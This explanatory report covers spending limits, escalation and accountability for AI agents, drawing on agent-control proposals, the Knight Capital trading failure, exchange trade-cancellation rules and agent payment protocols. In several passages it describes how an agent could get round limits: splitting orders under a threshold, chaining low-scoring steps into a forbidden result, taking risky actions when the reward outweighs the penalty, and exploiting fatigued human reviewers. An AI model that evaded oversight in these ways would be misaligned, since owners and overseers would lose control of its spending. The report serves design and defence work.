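# When AI agents exceed their limits: who decides, who responds and who pays

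## What a machine-checked limit is, and the decisions a breach forces

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent plans a step, carries it out, reads the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as what makes a system an agent. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers' queries.

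Agents can act faster than people can watch them, so the organisations that run them increasingly set machine-verifiable constraints, which are limits precise enough for software to check whether an action breaks them. Examples include a spending cap, a list of permitted systems and a ban on deleting data. An action that breaks one of these constraints is a breach, even if it does no harm. Software can detect many breaches reliably, but it can't determine what people should do about a breach or who should bear its cost.

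### A purchasing agent with a $500 limit

Suppose a dental clinic pays a bookkeeping company to handle its orders, and the company uses an agent to buy gloves, filling material and spare parts with money from the clinic's account. The agent may pay at most $500 at a time. The clinic is the owner, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The bookkeeping company is the deployer, which puts the agent to work and configures its access. Often a single organisation is both. The vendors are the companies that supply the model, the agent software, or a platform or tool the agent uses. A vendor that built the model is also its developer. If the agent debits an unrelated bakery's account by mistake, the bakery is a third party, meaning someone who is harmed by the agent and has no contract with its vendor, deployer or owner. A glove supplier with an unpaid invoice is not a third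 party in this sense, because it has a contract with the clinic.

The agent's mandate is the statement of what it is authorised to do, in this case to buy dental supplies in payments of up to $500. In payment systems, a mandate can be a digitally signed record. An exception is a decision by someone with authority to allow an action outside the constraint, or to accept it afterwards.

Before each payment, the software makes a simple comparison between the amount and the $500 limit. If the payment is $740 for a replacement pump, the software stops it. This check is very reliable, provided that the amount is correct and every payment passes through it.

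Now the clinic needs $960 worth of gloves, and the agent places two orders of $480. Both are within the limit, but if the clinic set it so that a person would look at any large purchase before the money left, the limit hasn't served its purpose. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the limit, since a supplier's website might split the order between two warehouses. The limit can also stop a purchase the clinic wants. Without the $740 pump, the clinic may have to send patients home, and its manager would have bought it immediately.

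Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* distinguishes the letter of a mandate, which is its checkable rules, from its spirit, which is a plain-language statement of the interest the mandate protects. A check can prove only whether an agent followed the letter.

Adding a weekly cap repairs part of this. Under the $500 rule alone, an agent could make a hundred payments of $500 and spend $50,000 without a breach. A cap of $2,000 in any seven days limits the loss. If the cap is worded so that the counter resets every Monday, the agent can spend $2,000 on Sunday and another $2,000 the next morning, so the cap needs a rolling seven-day window. Engineers also know how to fix a fault in which two payments sent at the same instant can both pass before the counter records either. Without that fix, an agent that has already spent $1,600 could send two payments of $400 at once and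 reach a total of $2,400.

The glove order is a harder case. It totals $960, well under the $2,000 cap, so the cap doesn't block it. If the clinic lowered the cap to $900, the second glove payment would fail, but so would the last of three unrelated, ordinary orders of $320, which also add up to $960. Only someone who knows why the clinic bought the goods can tell the two cases apart.

### Permission, response and payment

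Suppose the bookkeeping company checks the day's completed payments overnight and finds the $740 payment for the pump on Tuesday morning. There are now three decisions to make, and different people could make them.

Someone has to decide whether the payment may stand. The clinic's manager seems the natural choice, since the money is the clinic's, unless the clinic's bank or the bookkeeping company's insurer set the limit. In that case, the manager's consent does not lift it.

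Somebody also has to contain the breach by stopping the agent and limiting further damage. This means suspending the agent's access to the account, asking the supplier to hold the shipment, and finding out whether the same fault let other payments through. Somebody must also tell the clinic, and possibly the bank. The bookkeeping company is better placed to act than the clinic, because it holds the agent's passwords and the clinic may have no way to switch the agent off. An escalation path sets in advance the order in which a breach passes to people or bodies with more authority, and the time limits for passing it on. Acting quickly matters because an organisation cannot by itself reverse an action that it has committed across an organisational boundary; after that, as Reid and colleagues put it, recourse runs at human or legal speed.

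A breach also forces a decision about who pays for remediation, which means repairing the damage and compensating those who suffered it. If the supplier charges $110 to take the pump back, the clinic, the bookkeeping company and the software vendor can each argue that one of the others should pay.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If a manager accepts the payment, the bookkeeping company still has to look for other faults. A deployer that shut the agent down within five minutes may still owe the $110.

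A perfect log would help a great deal with the facts, but it would not settle who pays. Suppose it establishes three causes beyond dispute: the vendor's software update on Monday moved the check from before payment to overnight, the notice of the update reached the bookkeeping company but nobody opened it, and the clinic's receptionist had typed "urgent" into the order. Whether the receptionist's note amounts to permission still depends on the authority the clinic gave her, and whether the vendor should have done more than send a notice depends on its contract and on the law. A log can also establish less than this. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which investigators identify the agent at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable person or organisation, for instance because several agents share credentials.

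### SARC: what a constraint has to declare

The working paper *SARC* (Besanson, May 2026) is one detailed proposal for building limits into an agent's software. The name stands for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints. The first three terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and the paper adds constraints with equal status.

Penalising an agent for breaking a rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule, as the paper shows with a small calculation. Suppose a risky action has probability ε of ending in a violation, which carries a penalty M, and otherwise brings a gain G. Its average reward is positive whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M). With a gain of $100 and a penalty of $10,000, an agent that maximises its average reward will take the risk as long as the chance of a violation is below about 1%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold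 but never brings it to zero. A rule that must always hold therefore needs a check separate from the reward.

Each constraint must declare five fields and an operating point. For the clinic's limit the declaration might look like this:

| Field | What it declares | The clinic's $500 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The law, contract, ethical rule or company policy behind the limit | The clinic's purchasing policy |
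| Class | Hard (never permitted), soft (permitted at a stated cost) or escalation (a person decides) | Escalation |
| Predicate | The test that the software runs | Is this a payment, and is it above $500? |
| Verification point | Where in the agent's loop the test runs | Before the payment |
| Response protocol | What follows when the test fires | Hold the payment, ask a manager, refuse after ten minutes |
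| Operating point | The threshold, with the rates of false alarms and misses that the organisation accepts | $500, no misses |

The design enforces these declarations at four sites. When the agent proposes to pay $740 for the pump, the Pre-Action Gate tests the proposal before any money moves. It first checks the hard constraints, for example that the supplier is not on a sanctions list, and a failure there ends the run. If the proposal passes, its price triggers the $500 test, and the gate sends the payment to the Escalation Router, which holds it and forwards it to the group of managers listed in the declaration. If a manager approves, the payment goes ahead. If a manager changes it, say to a refurbished pump at $490, the gate runs every test again on the new version. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the system refuses the payment and the run ends.

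While an approved payment is under way, the Action-Time Monitor checks what could not be seen beforehand, such as accumulating costs, and can interrupt the payment. The Post-Action Auditor then compares the accounts before and after the payment. It can hold up the agent's next step but cannot undo the payment. Each pass through the loop leaves a record of the people and agents in the chain of authority, the tool they used and the constraints the software tested.

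The class field largely settles the first decision, who may allow an exception. If the clinic had declared its limit hard, the gate would have ended the run without asking anyone. Which class to choose is not obvious, even to the designer. The paper's running example, a €50,000 threshold for purchase orders, is an escalation constraint in its worked specification but a hard constraint in its test. When several people have a say, the design requires all of them to consent unless the declaration allows any one of them to approve alone, as when any senior doctor may override a limit in an emergency.

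When a manager refuses the $740 payment, the agent goes back to planning, and the $500 test doesn't prevent it from proposing two payments of $370 instead.

A spending cap over time could catch some of that, but not as the paper's sample sets it up. The sample cap is €500,000 in any 24 hours. It is classed as soft, and the Post-Action Auditor checks it only after a payment is complete. Overspending only delays the agent, and the delay grows with the overspend up to about two and a half minutes. A clinic that wants its weekly $2,000 to be a ceiling would have to declare the cap hard and place it at the gate.

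Besanson tested the design in a simulation of procurement. Each run contained 1,000 orders with a median of about €4,900, and the simulated agent was rewarded for total spending, which gave it an incentive to break the rules. The paper compares five set-ups across 50 random runs. When orders were checked only after the fact, an average of 26.8 orders above €50,000 went through per run. None went through with SARC, with simple if-then rules in the agent's software, or with a general-purpose policy engine. The test shows that checking before payment works for a plain limit on single payments, but it gives no reason to prefer SARC to something simpler for that purpose.

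The difference appeared in the rolling cap, where overspends fell from about 937 per run with the policy engine to 98.8. According to the paper, the delay rule produced this drop, and a policy engine with the same rule should do about as well. When the checks themselves were faulty, with the test missing 10% of violations and enforcement failing 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders got through per run.

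These results all come from a simulation. The delays that the checks add are assumptions, and the test included no attacks on the agent. The simulation draws order amounts at random, so it doesn't include the glove problem, in which somebody splits an order to stay under a threshold.

### Rules on whole sequences of actions

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (March 2026) that the violations organisations care about are often properties of a sequence of actions. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless, but doing the first and then the second may leak data. A permission system that checks each action separately cannot detect such a leak.

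Their rules therefore take four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has already taken, the step it proposes next, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. Each rule returns π, the probability that the proposed step violates it. The system combines these into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, the probability that the step violates at least one rule. Depending on the score, the system allows the step, pauses the run for a correction or a human decision, or blocks the step and ends the task. An ordinary permission list is a special case in which the rules ignore the agent's earlier steps.

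For the clinic, such a rule could add up all payments to one supplier over seven days and return 1 when the sum exceeds $500. The second glove payment would then fail because it brings the total to $960. If the bookkeeping company runs two agents for the clinic and each buys one batch, neither agent's path contains the whole purchase, so the rule has to check the shared record. An agent could still evade the rule by buying the second batch from another supplier. The rule would also block legitimate purchases, such as gloves on Monday and masks from the same supplier on Thursday, if they total more than $500.

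This approach differs from SARC in emphasis, since a SARC test can also draw on past spending, and Besanson regards the two as complementary. Both have little evidence behind them. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Kyvvu, the company where two of them work, has built an engine based on this approach, but its scores are for now rough indicators of severity, since nobody has the data to turn them into real probabilities. This matters because the formula combines ten mild scores of 0.1, each from a different rule, into a score of 0.65, which could block a payment that no single rule would block.

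Deliberate evasion is another open problem they list. An agent that models the rules could find a series of steps that each score low but together produce a forbidden result. In March 2026, they thought it reasonable to assume that current agents do not do this, but called the assumption fragile. Simulating the agent's next few steps before allowing the current one might help, but they leave open whether that can be made reliable.

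Haryanto proposes using software to check the purpose directly. After the fixed rules have passed an action, a second AI model compares it with the plain-language purpose and looks for loopholes. The model can change an approval into a refusal or a question for a human, but it can't change either of those into an approval. Of the three designs, only this one might notice that the two glove orders are really one without a rule written for the case. It is untested, however, and the other authors have reasons to keep AI models out of the check. Besanson objects that a second model adds delay and brings in the same unpredictability that the check is meant to contain. Kaptein and colleagues want every rule to give the same output for the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. These objections seem strong if the model has the final word, but weaker if it can only ask for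 human review, in which case a person still decides whether the action fits the purpose.

### The person at the end of the queue

An Escalation Router works only if a particular person has the authority and time to answer. Otherwise, the $740 payment waits in a queue that nobody is responsible for. Approval prompts, the requests for permission that many agents already show their users, have the same problem.

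SARC addresses the problem of time by making staffing part of the specification. If λ requests arrive an hour and each of c operators handles μ an hour, the average wait is W = P/(cμ − λ), where P is the probability that a new request has to wait. The wait must be shorter than the period in which the action can still be undone, or held without mounting cost. The paper assumes two operators who need six minutes per case. If they are busy 42% of the time, as in the simulation, the average wait is about 77 seconds. If they are busy 90% of the time, it is nearly 26 minutes, far beyond a ten-minute deadline.

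Even the comfortable case has less margin than it appears to, because the formula covers the wait but not the time an operator spends deciding. Under the paper's assumption about how decision times vary, about 19% of cases would take longer than ten minutes even if an operator picked them up at once, and the system would refuse all of those. Operators would also have about 16 hours of work for every 1,000 orders, from some 160 requests at six minutes each.

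If nobody responds before the deadline, the system refuses the request. Besanson insists on this because a system that approves requests whenever nobody is available has no oversight when it is busiest. Refusal is sound for most payments, but the owner bears the consequences. If a clinic's pump breaks on a Saturday, the payment to fix it is refused because nobody is in the office to approve it.

Reviewers run short of attention before they run short of time. Haryanto describes a hypothetical attack in which a manager receives 200 legitimate requests a day for a week, approves them all correctly, grows careless in the second week and approves a malicious one on the fifteenth day. Reid and colleagues list the same failure, in which reviewers rubber-stamp repeated requests, among the main risks of current systems. Proposed remedies include limiting the number of requests, prioritising high-stakes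 ones and requiring a second approver for unusual cases. Kaptein and colleagues would ask a human only when the agent's actions so far justify it, and would show the reviewer the relevant steps. None of these researchers claims that their proposals would prevent a tired person from making a mistake.

The designs differ more on authority. SARC's sample specification sends requests to a group, "procurement managers". Haryanto requires the mandate to name a human who assumes responsibility for actions outside its scope, and bars the agent from changing that entry. A named person suits the clinic better than a group, because each of four managers can easily leave a request to the others. But writing a name into a file does not give that person the power to commit the clinic's money, nor does it bind a vendor or a bakery that never agreed to the file.

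Besanson concedes that SARC "does not solve organizational accountability", and that a constraint without an owner will decay no matter where the software enforces it. Besanson recommends that every rule have an owner, an approval record and a history of changes, and leaves that work to the organisation that deploys the agent. Reid and colleagues ask for an identifiable party to answer for each agent, its actions and its guardrails, much as managers answer for their staff. They leave it to lawyers and regulators to work out how existing legal doctrine would hold that party to account.

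## Stock exchanges: who may cancel trades made by a faulty program

US brokers and stock exchanges faced these questions long before AI purchasing agents had budgets. Brokers' programs send orders to exchanges faster than people can read them, subject to numerical limits on price, size and the broker's own money. When a trade goes wrong, an officer of the exchange decides whether to cancel it. Unlike today's AI agents, these programs followed fixed instructions and did not plan, interpret a goal or choose tools. But they posed a similar problem, because a program could commit its operator to thousands of transactions with strangers before anyone noticed a fault.

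### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made trades that nobody had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

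The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the exchanges had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to a different place in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to SMARS's servers but missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

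The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when a Knight system began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the opening, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, its staff did not usually read them, and it had no procedure for passing them to someone whose job was to respond.

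When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg. Because its counter no longer worked, it kept sending orders after the exchanges had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares pile up from the start. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so the person watching had to remember it, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

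Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

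Knight's eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. At that rate, asking a manager for permission helps only if the software holds the orders while the manager decides, as the gate in Besanson's SARC design does. Knight's monitoring screen showed trades after they had happened and could not hold orders.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the servers or a procedure for handling the emails could have averted the accident. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a control could have enforced a simple, machine-verifiable rule that the small orders may not add up to more than the customer asked for. Knight did cap prices at 9.5% from the best quoted price, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

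Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, about 2.6% of what it had already lost. It also accepted a censure and agreed to hire an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without the SEC staff's consent. The order mentions "significant net capital problems", meaning trouble with the minimum funds a broker must hold, but does not identify who supplied the money to rescue the firm. Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, in July 2013.

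In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury, and the order provided no compensation for the investors who got worse prices.

### The broker answers for the limit

The rule that Knight broke was less than two years old when the accident happened. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and the case against Knight was its first enforcement action under the rule, as the SEC (2013) announced. "Market access" mostly means the ability to trade directly on an exchange that comes with being a member, according to the text of the rule in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. The rule requires a broker with that access to check several things before an order reaches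 the market:

- The order must not take the customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Its price and size must be within set bounds, both for the single order and for orders over a short period.
- It must not look like a duplicate of an earlier order.
- It must comply with the regulations that apply to the trade.

The total limit resembles the clinic's weekly cap, and when it is checked matters as much as its size. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but they did not include outstanding orders, and its main monitoring tool worked only after a trade. The SEC treated this as a violation because the rule requires controls that stop an excessive order before it is entered.

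These duties apply even when the broker has no part in the decision to trade. Large customers often run their own programs and send orders to the exchange under the broker's identification. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, expressly includes brokers that give customers this direct access. The SEC describes brokers as gatekeepers who must control the risks of access to avoid endangering themselves, other traders or the financial system.

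Choosing the broker is practical because the exchange deals with the broker as its member and may know nothing about the fund whose program generated the order. An exchange also sees only the orders sent to it, while the broker can add up all the orders a customer sends through it to every market, and can cut the customer off.

A broker can't easily transfer this duty to someone else. It may buy risk-control tools from an independent supplier. But according to SEC staff guidance reported by the National Law Review, it may hand control of specific regulatory checks to a client only if the client is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Even then, the broker that provides the access keeps overall responsibility for the system of controls, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

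The rule makes whoever grants access responsible for enforcing the limit. It requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", so a broker with good controls can still suffer an accident without breaking it. The rule also doesn't determine who finally bears a loss. If a customer's program malfunctions and the broker lacked the required checks, the broker answers to the regulator, but it may still have a claim against the customer under their contract.

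The rule also requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. This did little good at Knight. The compliance department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing the wording. The SEC held that this was different from certifying that the controls did comply.

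Knight had already had a similar failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Making one executive responsible gives a regulator someone to hold to account, but that executive still depends on what the staff have thought to examine.

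### Who may cancel a trade

Exchanges have a procedure for undoing trades when limits fail. NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions*, in the version filed with the SEC in 2022, defines a trade as "clearly erroneous" when there is an obvious error in one of its terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the name of the stock. Only a member of the exchange may request a review, for an order it submitted by mistake for itself or a customer. An ordinary investor has to go through a broker.

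A request to cancel a trade must arrive in writing within 30 minutes of the trade. The exchange then notifies the other side, and an exchange officer either voids the trade or lets it stand. The officer usually decides within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest before regular trading begins the next day. Officers may also open a review without a request.

A member that disagrees has another 30 minutes to appeal. The appeal goes to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms unconnected to any party in the dispute. If the panel upholds the officer's decision, the member that appealed pays $500. The panel's decision is final within the exchange, but the parties can still take their dispute to arbitration. Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) also discourages weak complaints, with a $250 fee for each unsuccessful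 one after the first two in a month.

Exchange officers had more freedom in deciding which trades to cancel until September 2010, when the SEC approved rules that held exchanges more strictly to numerical standards. The rules followed the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of NYSE, wrote in a Federal Register notice (2022) that their purpose was to give greater certainty about which trades will stand. A trader who has just bought shares may want to sell them within seconds, which is risky if an officer can still cancel the purchase.

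The exchanges have since moved most of the protection to before the trade. In 2013 they introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a band around each stock's recent price and is meant to prevent trades outside it. A stock trading at $20 might have a band from $18 to $22. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading.

Since October 2022, a trade made inside the band during regular hours normally stands. An officer may still review a trade if the security has no bands, such as a warrant, if the bands were unavailable at the time, or if a technical fault at the exchange let the trade through outside the band.

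Another exception covers bands that the system calculated correctly from a wrong price. In an example from NYSE Arca's notice, a company merges every ten of its shares into one, so a $5 share becomes a $50 share. If the stock still opens at $5, the system sets a band from $4.50 to $5.50, which keeps trading near the wrong price. An officer may then use $50 as the reference price and cancel trades that are too far from it. Officers retain discretion mainly for cases where the automatic check was missing, broken or given a wrong number.

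Outside regular hours, and for securities without bands, the older test still applies. It measures how far the disputed price is from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before the trade. NYSE and Nasdaq use the same thresholds. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, also uses them in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, its parallel rule for trades made away from the exchanges.

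| Situation | Threshold in regular hours (securities without bands) | Threshold outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Reference price above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Reference price above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Error in 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Error in 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last sold for $40 and a program buys it before the opening at $43. That price is 7.5% above the last sale, which is below the 10% threshold, so the purchase will usually stand. At $45 the difference is 12.5%, and the officer would normally cancel the purchase. In cases involving fewer than five stocks, the officer may also consider other circumstances, including recent news about the company or a system malfunction.

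In April 2026 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to trade for 23 hours a day, five days a week, and Nasdaq planned to apply its clearly-erroneous rules at night too (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC*, 2026). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds night-time price bands, generally 20% below and above recent prices, which the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December 2026. Trading will not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of a band, but the listing exchange may halt a stock for the rest of the night.

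### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Price bands did not yet exist in August 2012, so Knight could ask the exchanges to review its trades even though it had made them in regular hours. Its program had traded in 154 stocks, so the last row of the table applied. Under a uniform rule in place since 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades from an error in 20 or more stocks only if the price was at least 30% away from the reference price.

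Few of the price moves in the SEC's order are clearly that large. The order reports moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks where Knight accounted for a large share of the trading, and of more than 10% in 37 of those. A purchase 12% above the reference price would have fallen well short of the threshold for cancellation. The order does not list the trades that the exchanges did cancel, but most of Knight's unwanted trades must have stood, because it lost $460 million on the resulting positions.

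Oddly, a price deviation of 3% can be enough to cancel a program's mistaken trade in a single $60 stock, but if the program makes the same mistake in 154 stocks, the deviation has to be 30%. The justification in the rules is that so many trades may need "immediate finality". Someone who sold shares to Knight at 9:40 may have used the money to buy something else at 9:41, and cancelling the first trade would undo the sale but not the purchase it paid for. For the same reason, nobody can appeal when several markets rule together on an event of this kind.

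Another argument for leaving the loss with Knight is that a broker that could cancel its losing trades would have less reason to pay for a second technician. But some traders profited from the malfunction at Knight's expense, and it's hard to argue that they had earned the money. The exchanges' rule allows such windfalls for the sake of certainty.

Knight would probably have no more success in getting its trades cancelled today. Trades inside the price bands would stand, and the exchanges' exception for technical faults covers their own systems, not a broker's. FINRA's rule for off-exchange trades is slightly broader because it can cover a fault at a member firm. But the trade must have been priced outside the band, and a firm requesting a review must certify that the fault was genuine.

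Under these rules, the result does not depend on whether anyone at the broker authorised the trade. Nobody at Knight had decided to buy those shares, but the sellers could not have known that, and most of them had traded at believable prices. The same reasoning would protect the supplier that sold the dental clinic the $740 pump at its usual price. The sale would stand, and the clinic and its bookkeeping company would have to settle between themselves who should bear the cost of the broken limit.

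### What AI agents have in common with trading programs

The exchanges' procedure depends on a rulebook that both sides of a trade have accepted. When a trade involves several markets, they coordinate, and FINRA will generally follow an exchange that has cancelled similar trades. A similar arrangement is possible for an AI agent that stays on one platform, because the operator can set terms for every account. But many agents work across several platforms. If the bookkeeping company's agent reads a message in one firm's email service, orders from another firm's shop and changes a record in a third firm's database, three contracts apply. There may be no official with authority over all three, and the bakery whose account the agent debits by mistake may not have signed any of them.

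Exchanges also know who their members are. Each order comes through a registered broker that must hold a minimum amount of capital and can lose its access. An AI agent usually works through an account in somebody's name, but shared credentials can hide who is responsible, and a company needs no licence or capital reserve to give an agent its password.

Reversibility is the feature of stock trades that agents' actions most often lack. Shares of a company are interchangeable, so cancelling a trade soon afterwards puts both sides roughly where they began. Even so, there are time limits. When FINRA cancels a series of trades based on the same false information about a company, it can't cancel those that have already settled. Some agents' actions can also be reversed. Card networks, for example, can reverse a disputed payment. But nobody can undo the disclosure of patients' records in an email,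 and a deleted file can be recovered only if someone kept a copy.

The numerical test is also hard to apply outside stock exchanges. An officer can compare a trade with the last sale, and a clinic could compare the price of gloves with last month's invoice, but there is no reference price for a deleted database.

The principle behind the Market Access Rule is easier to apply to AI agents, because it needs neither a shared rulebook nor a way to reverse the action. An agent can act only through accounts, keys and tools that somebody has given it, and whoever gave them can usually cap or withdraw them. But several parties may have helped give the agent access. The clinic's bank provides the account, the clinic shares it with the bookkeeping company, and the bookkeeping company connects the agent. In share trading, the SEC placed the duty to control access on one party, the broker, and left it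 little room to pass that duty on.

The choice is less obvious for the clinic. The bank can block any payment, but it can't tell whether a pump is necessary. The bookkeeping company can judge the purchase and switch off the agent, but it may not be able to pay for a serious mistake unless it has insurance or a share in a mutual fund for losses.

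## Agent payments: signed spending limits and the rules for disputed charges

A bank can block an agent's payment, but it can only enforce a limit it knows about. Since 2025, payment companies have been building ways to attach the owner's limit to the purchase, with a signature that shows who approved it. If a bad charge still gets through, the card networks' long-established refund procedure can return the customer's money before anyone has determined who was at fault. But the procedure was designed for payments that a cardholder either made or didn't make, and overspending by an agent doesn't fit either category well.

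### What the user signs and what the agent presents

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stop matching if anyone changes the signed text. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it approves one specific purchase.

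Suppose a user wants running shoes for up to $120 and doesn't want to watch the agent shop. The purchase has six steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They list the acceptable shoes by product number, the permitted shops, the card and the $120 maximum.
2. A "trusted surface" shows these to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, such as a banking app. The user approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them, and normally an expiry time.
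3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed statement of the goods and the total price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket with its own key. They contain a code computed from the shop's statement, so they won't work for a different basket.
5. The credential provider, which is the wallet or bank that holds the card details, compares the payment with the user's conditions. If it complies, the provider releases a payment token for this purchase.
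6. The shop compares the goods with the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. Both issue signed receipts.

The $120 maximum is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the processor and possibly the card network. The shop normally checks only the checkout mandate, so it doesn't see the maximum and can't raise its price to match it. But this also means that a shop that charges $138 may not have known the maximum was $120.

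Under AP2, if the basket costs $138, the credential provider must refuse the payment and return a signed error. The agent can't approve the difference, but the user can by going back to the trusted surface and signing for the $138 basket directly. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a condition the checking software doesn't recognise also counts as a failure, and the shop or credential provider can then bring the user back to decide.

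The design also handles the dental clinic's glove order better than a plain $500 cap does. All the goods in a checkout mandate must be in one basket, so an agent can't use the same mandate for two half-orders. But this also makes the purchase fail if the supplier's website splits the order between warehouses. The rule against using one mandate twice depends mainly on the shopping agent's software. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

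One weakness is that the agent writes the text that the user signs, so the user has to notice if the agent misunderstood the request. The units also need care, because the documentation defines the maximum payment in whole cents but gives an example of 100.50, apparently in dollars. In one of the two arrangements that AP2 describes, the company that provides the agent uses its own key to sign on the user's behalf and vouches that the user agreed. If the user later denies having seen the $120 screen, the main evidence comes from a company with an interest in the dispute. The other arrangement uses a credential that a bank or another outside issuer gave the user beforehand.

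After the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what each party approved. The documentation suggests that a card network could compare them with the customer's complaint. But AP2 leaves it to others to set the dispute procedure and decide how long these records must be kept. The mandates also don't include the conversation in which the user told the agent what to buy.

### The card networks' own schemes

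Visa started from a different problem. Shops' defences against bots can block a customer's legitimate agent. Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare and released it in October 2025 to help shops recognise approved agents. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an undated article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes the protocol's three signed parts: one shows that the network has approved the agent, one links the agent to a customer, and one protects the payment details.

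Visa enforces spending limits in its own network. In *Security and Trust*, Visa gives the example of a customer who asks for shoes and sets a $100 limit, and promises that the network will check every agent purchase in real time. Companies depend more on Visa under this approach than they do under AP2, which lets several companies verify the user's signed conditions for themselves. Visa also arbitrates disputes.

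Mastercard's Agent Pay programme issues payment tokens to agents. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, an AP2-compatible framework for recording what a user authorised. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a separate Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to FBT Gibbons, this protocol gives the agent a token that works for one shop and one basket total, and the AI model never handles the card details.

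More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body that also received Verifiable Intent. On 28 July 2026, Lumar, a website-analysis company, still listed AP2 as an early pilot with no verified use by third parties in live commerce.

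On 2 July 2026, Visa announced that agents had completed live purchases from independent European merchants. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter from TinyFish, counts more than 30 participating card issuers, including Barclays, ING and Revolut, but only four merchants, one of them the travel site lastminute.com.

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's new framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's rulebook now requires identity verification and a network-issued token for these payments, while Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents.

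### How a disputed charge moves

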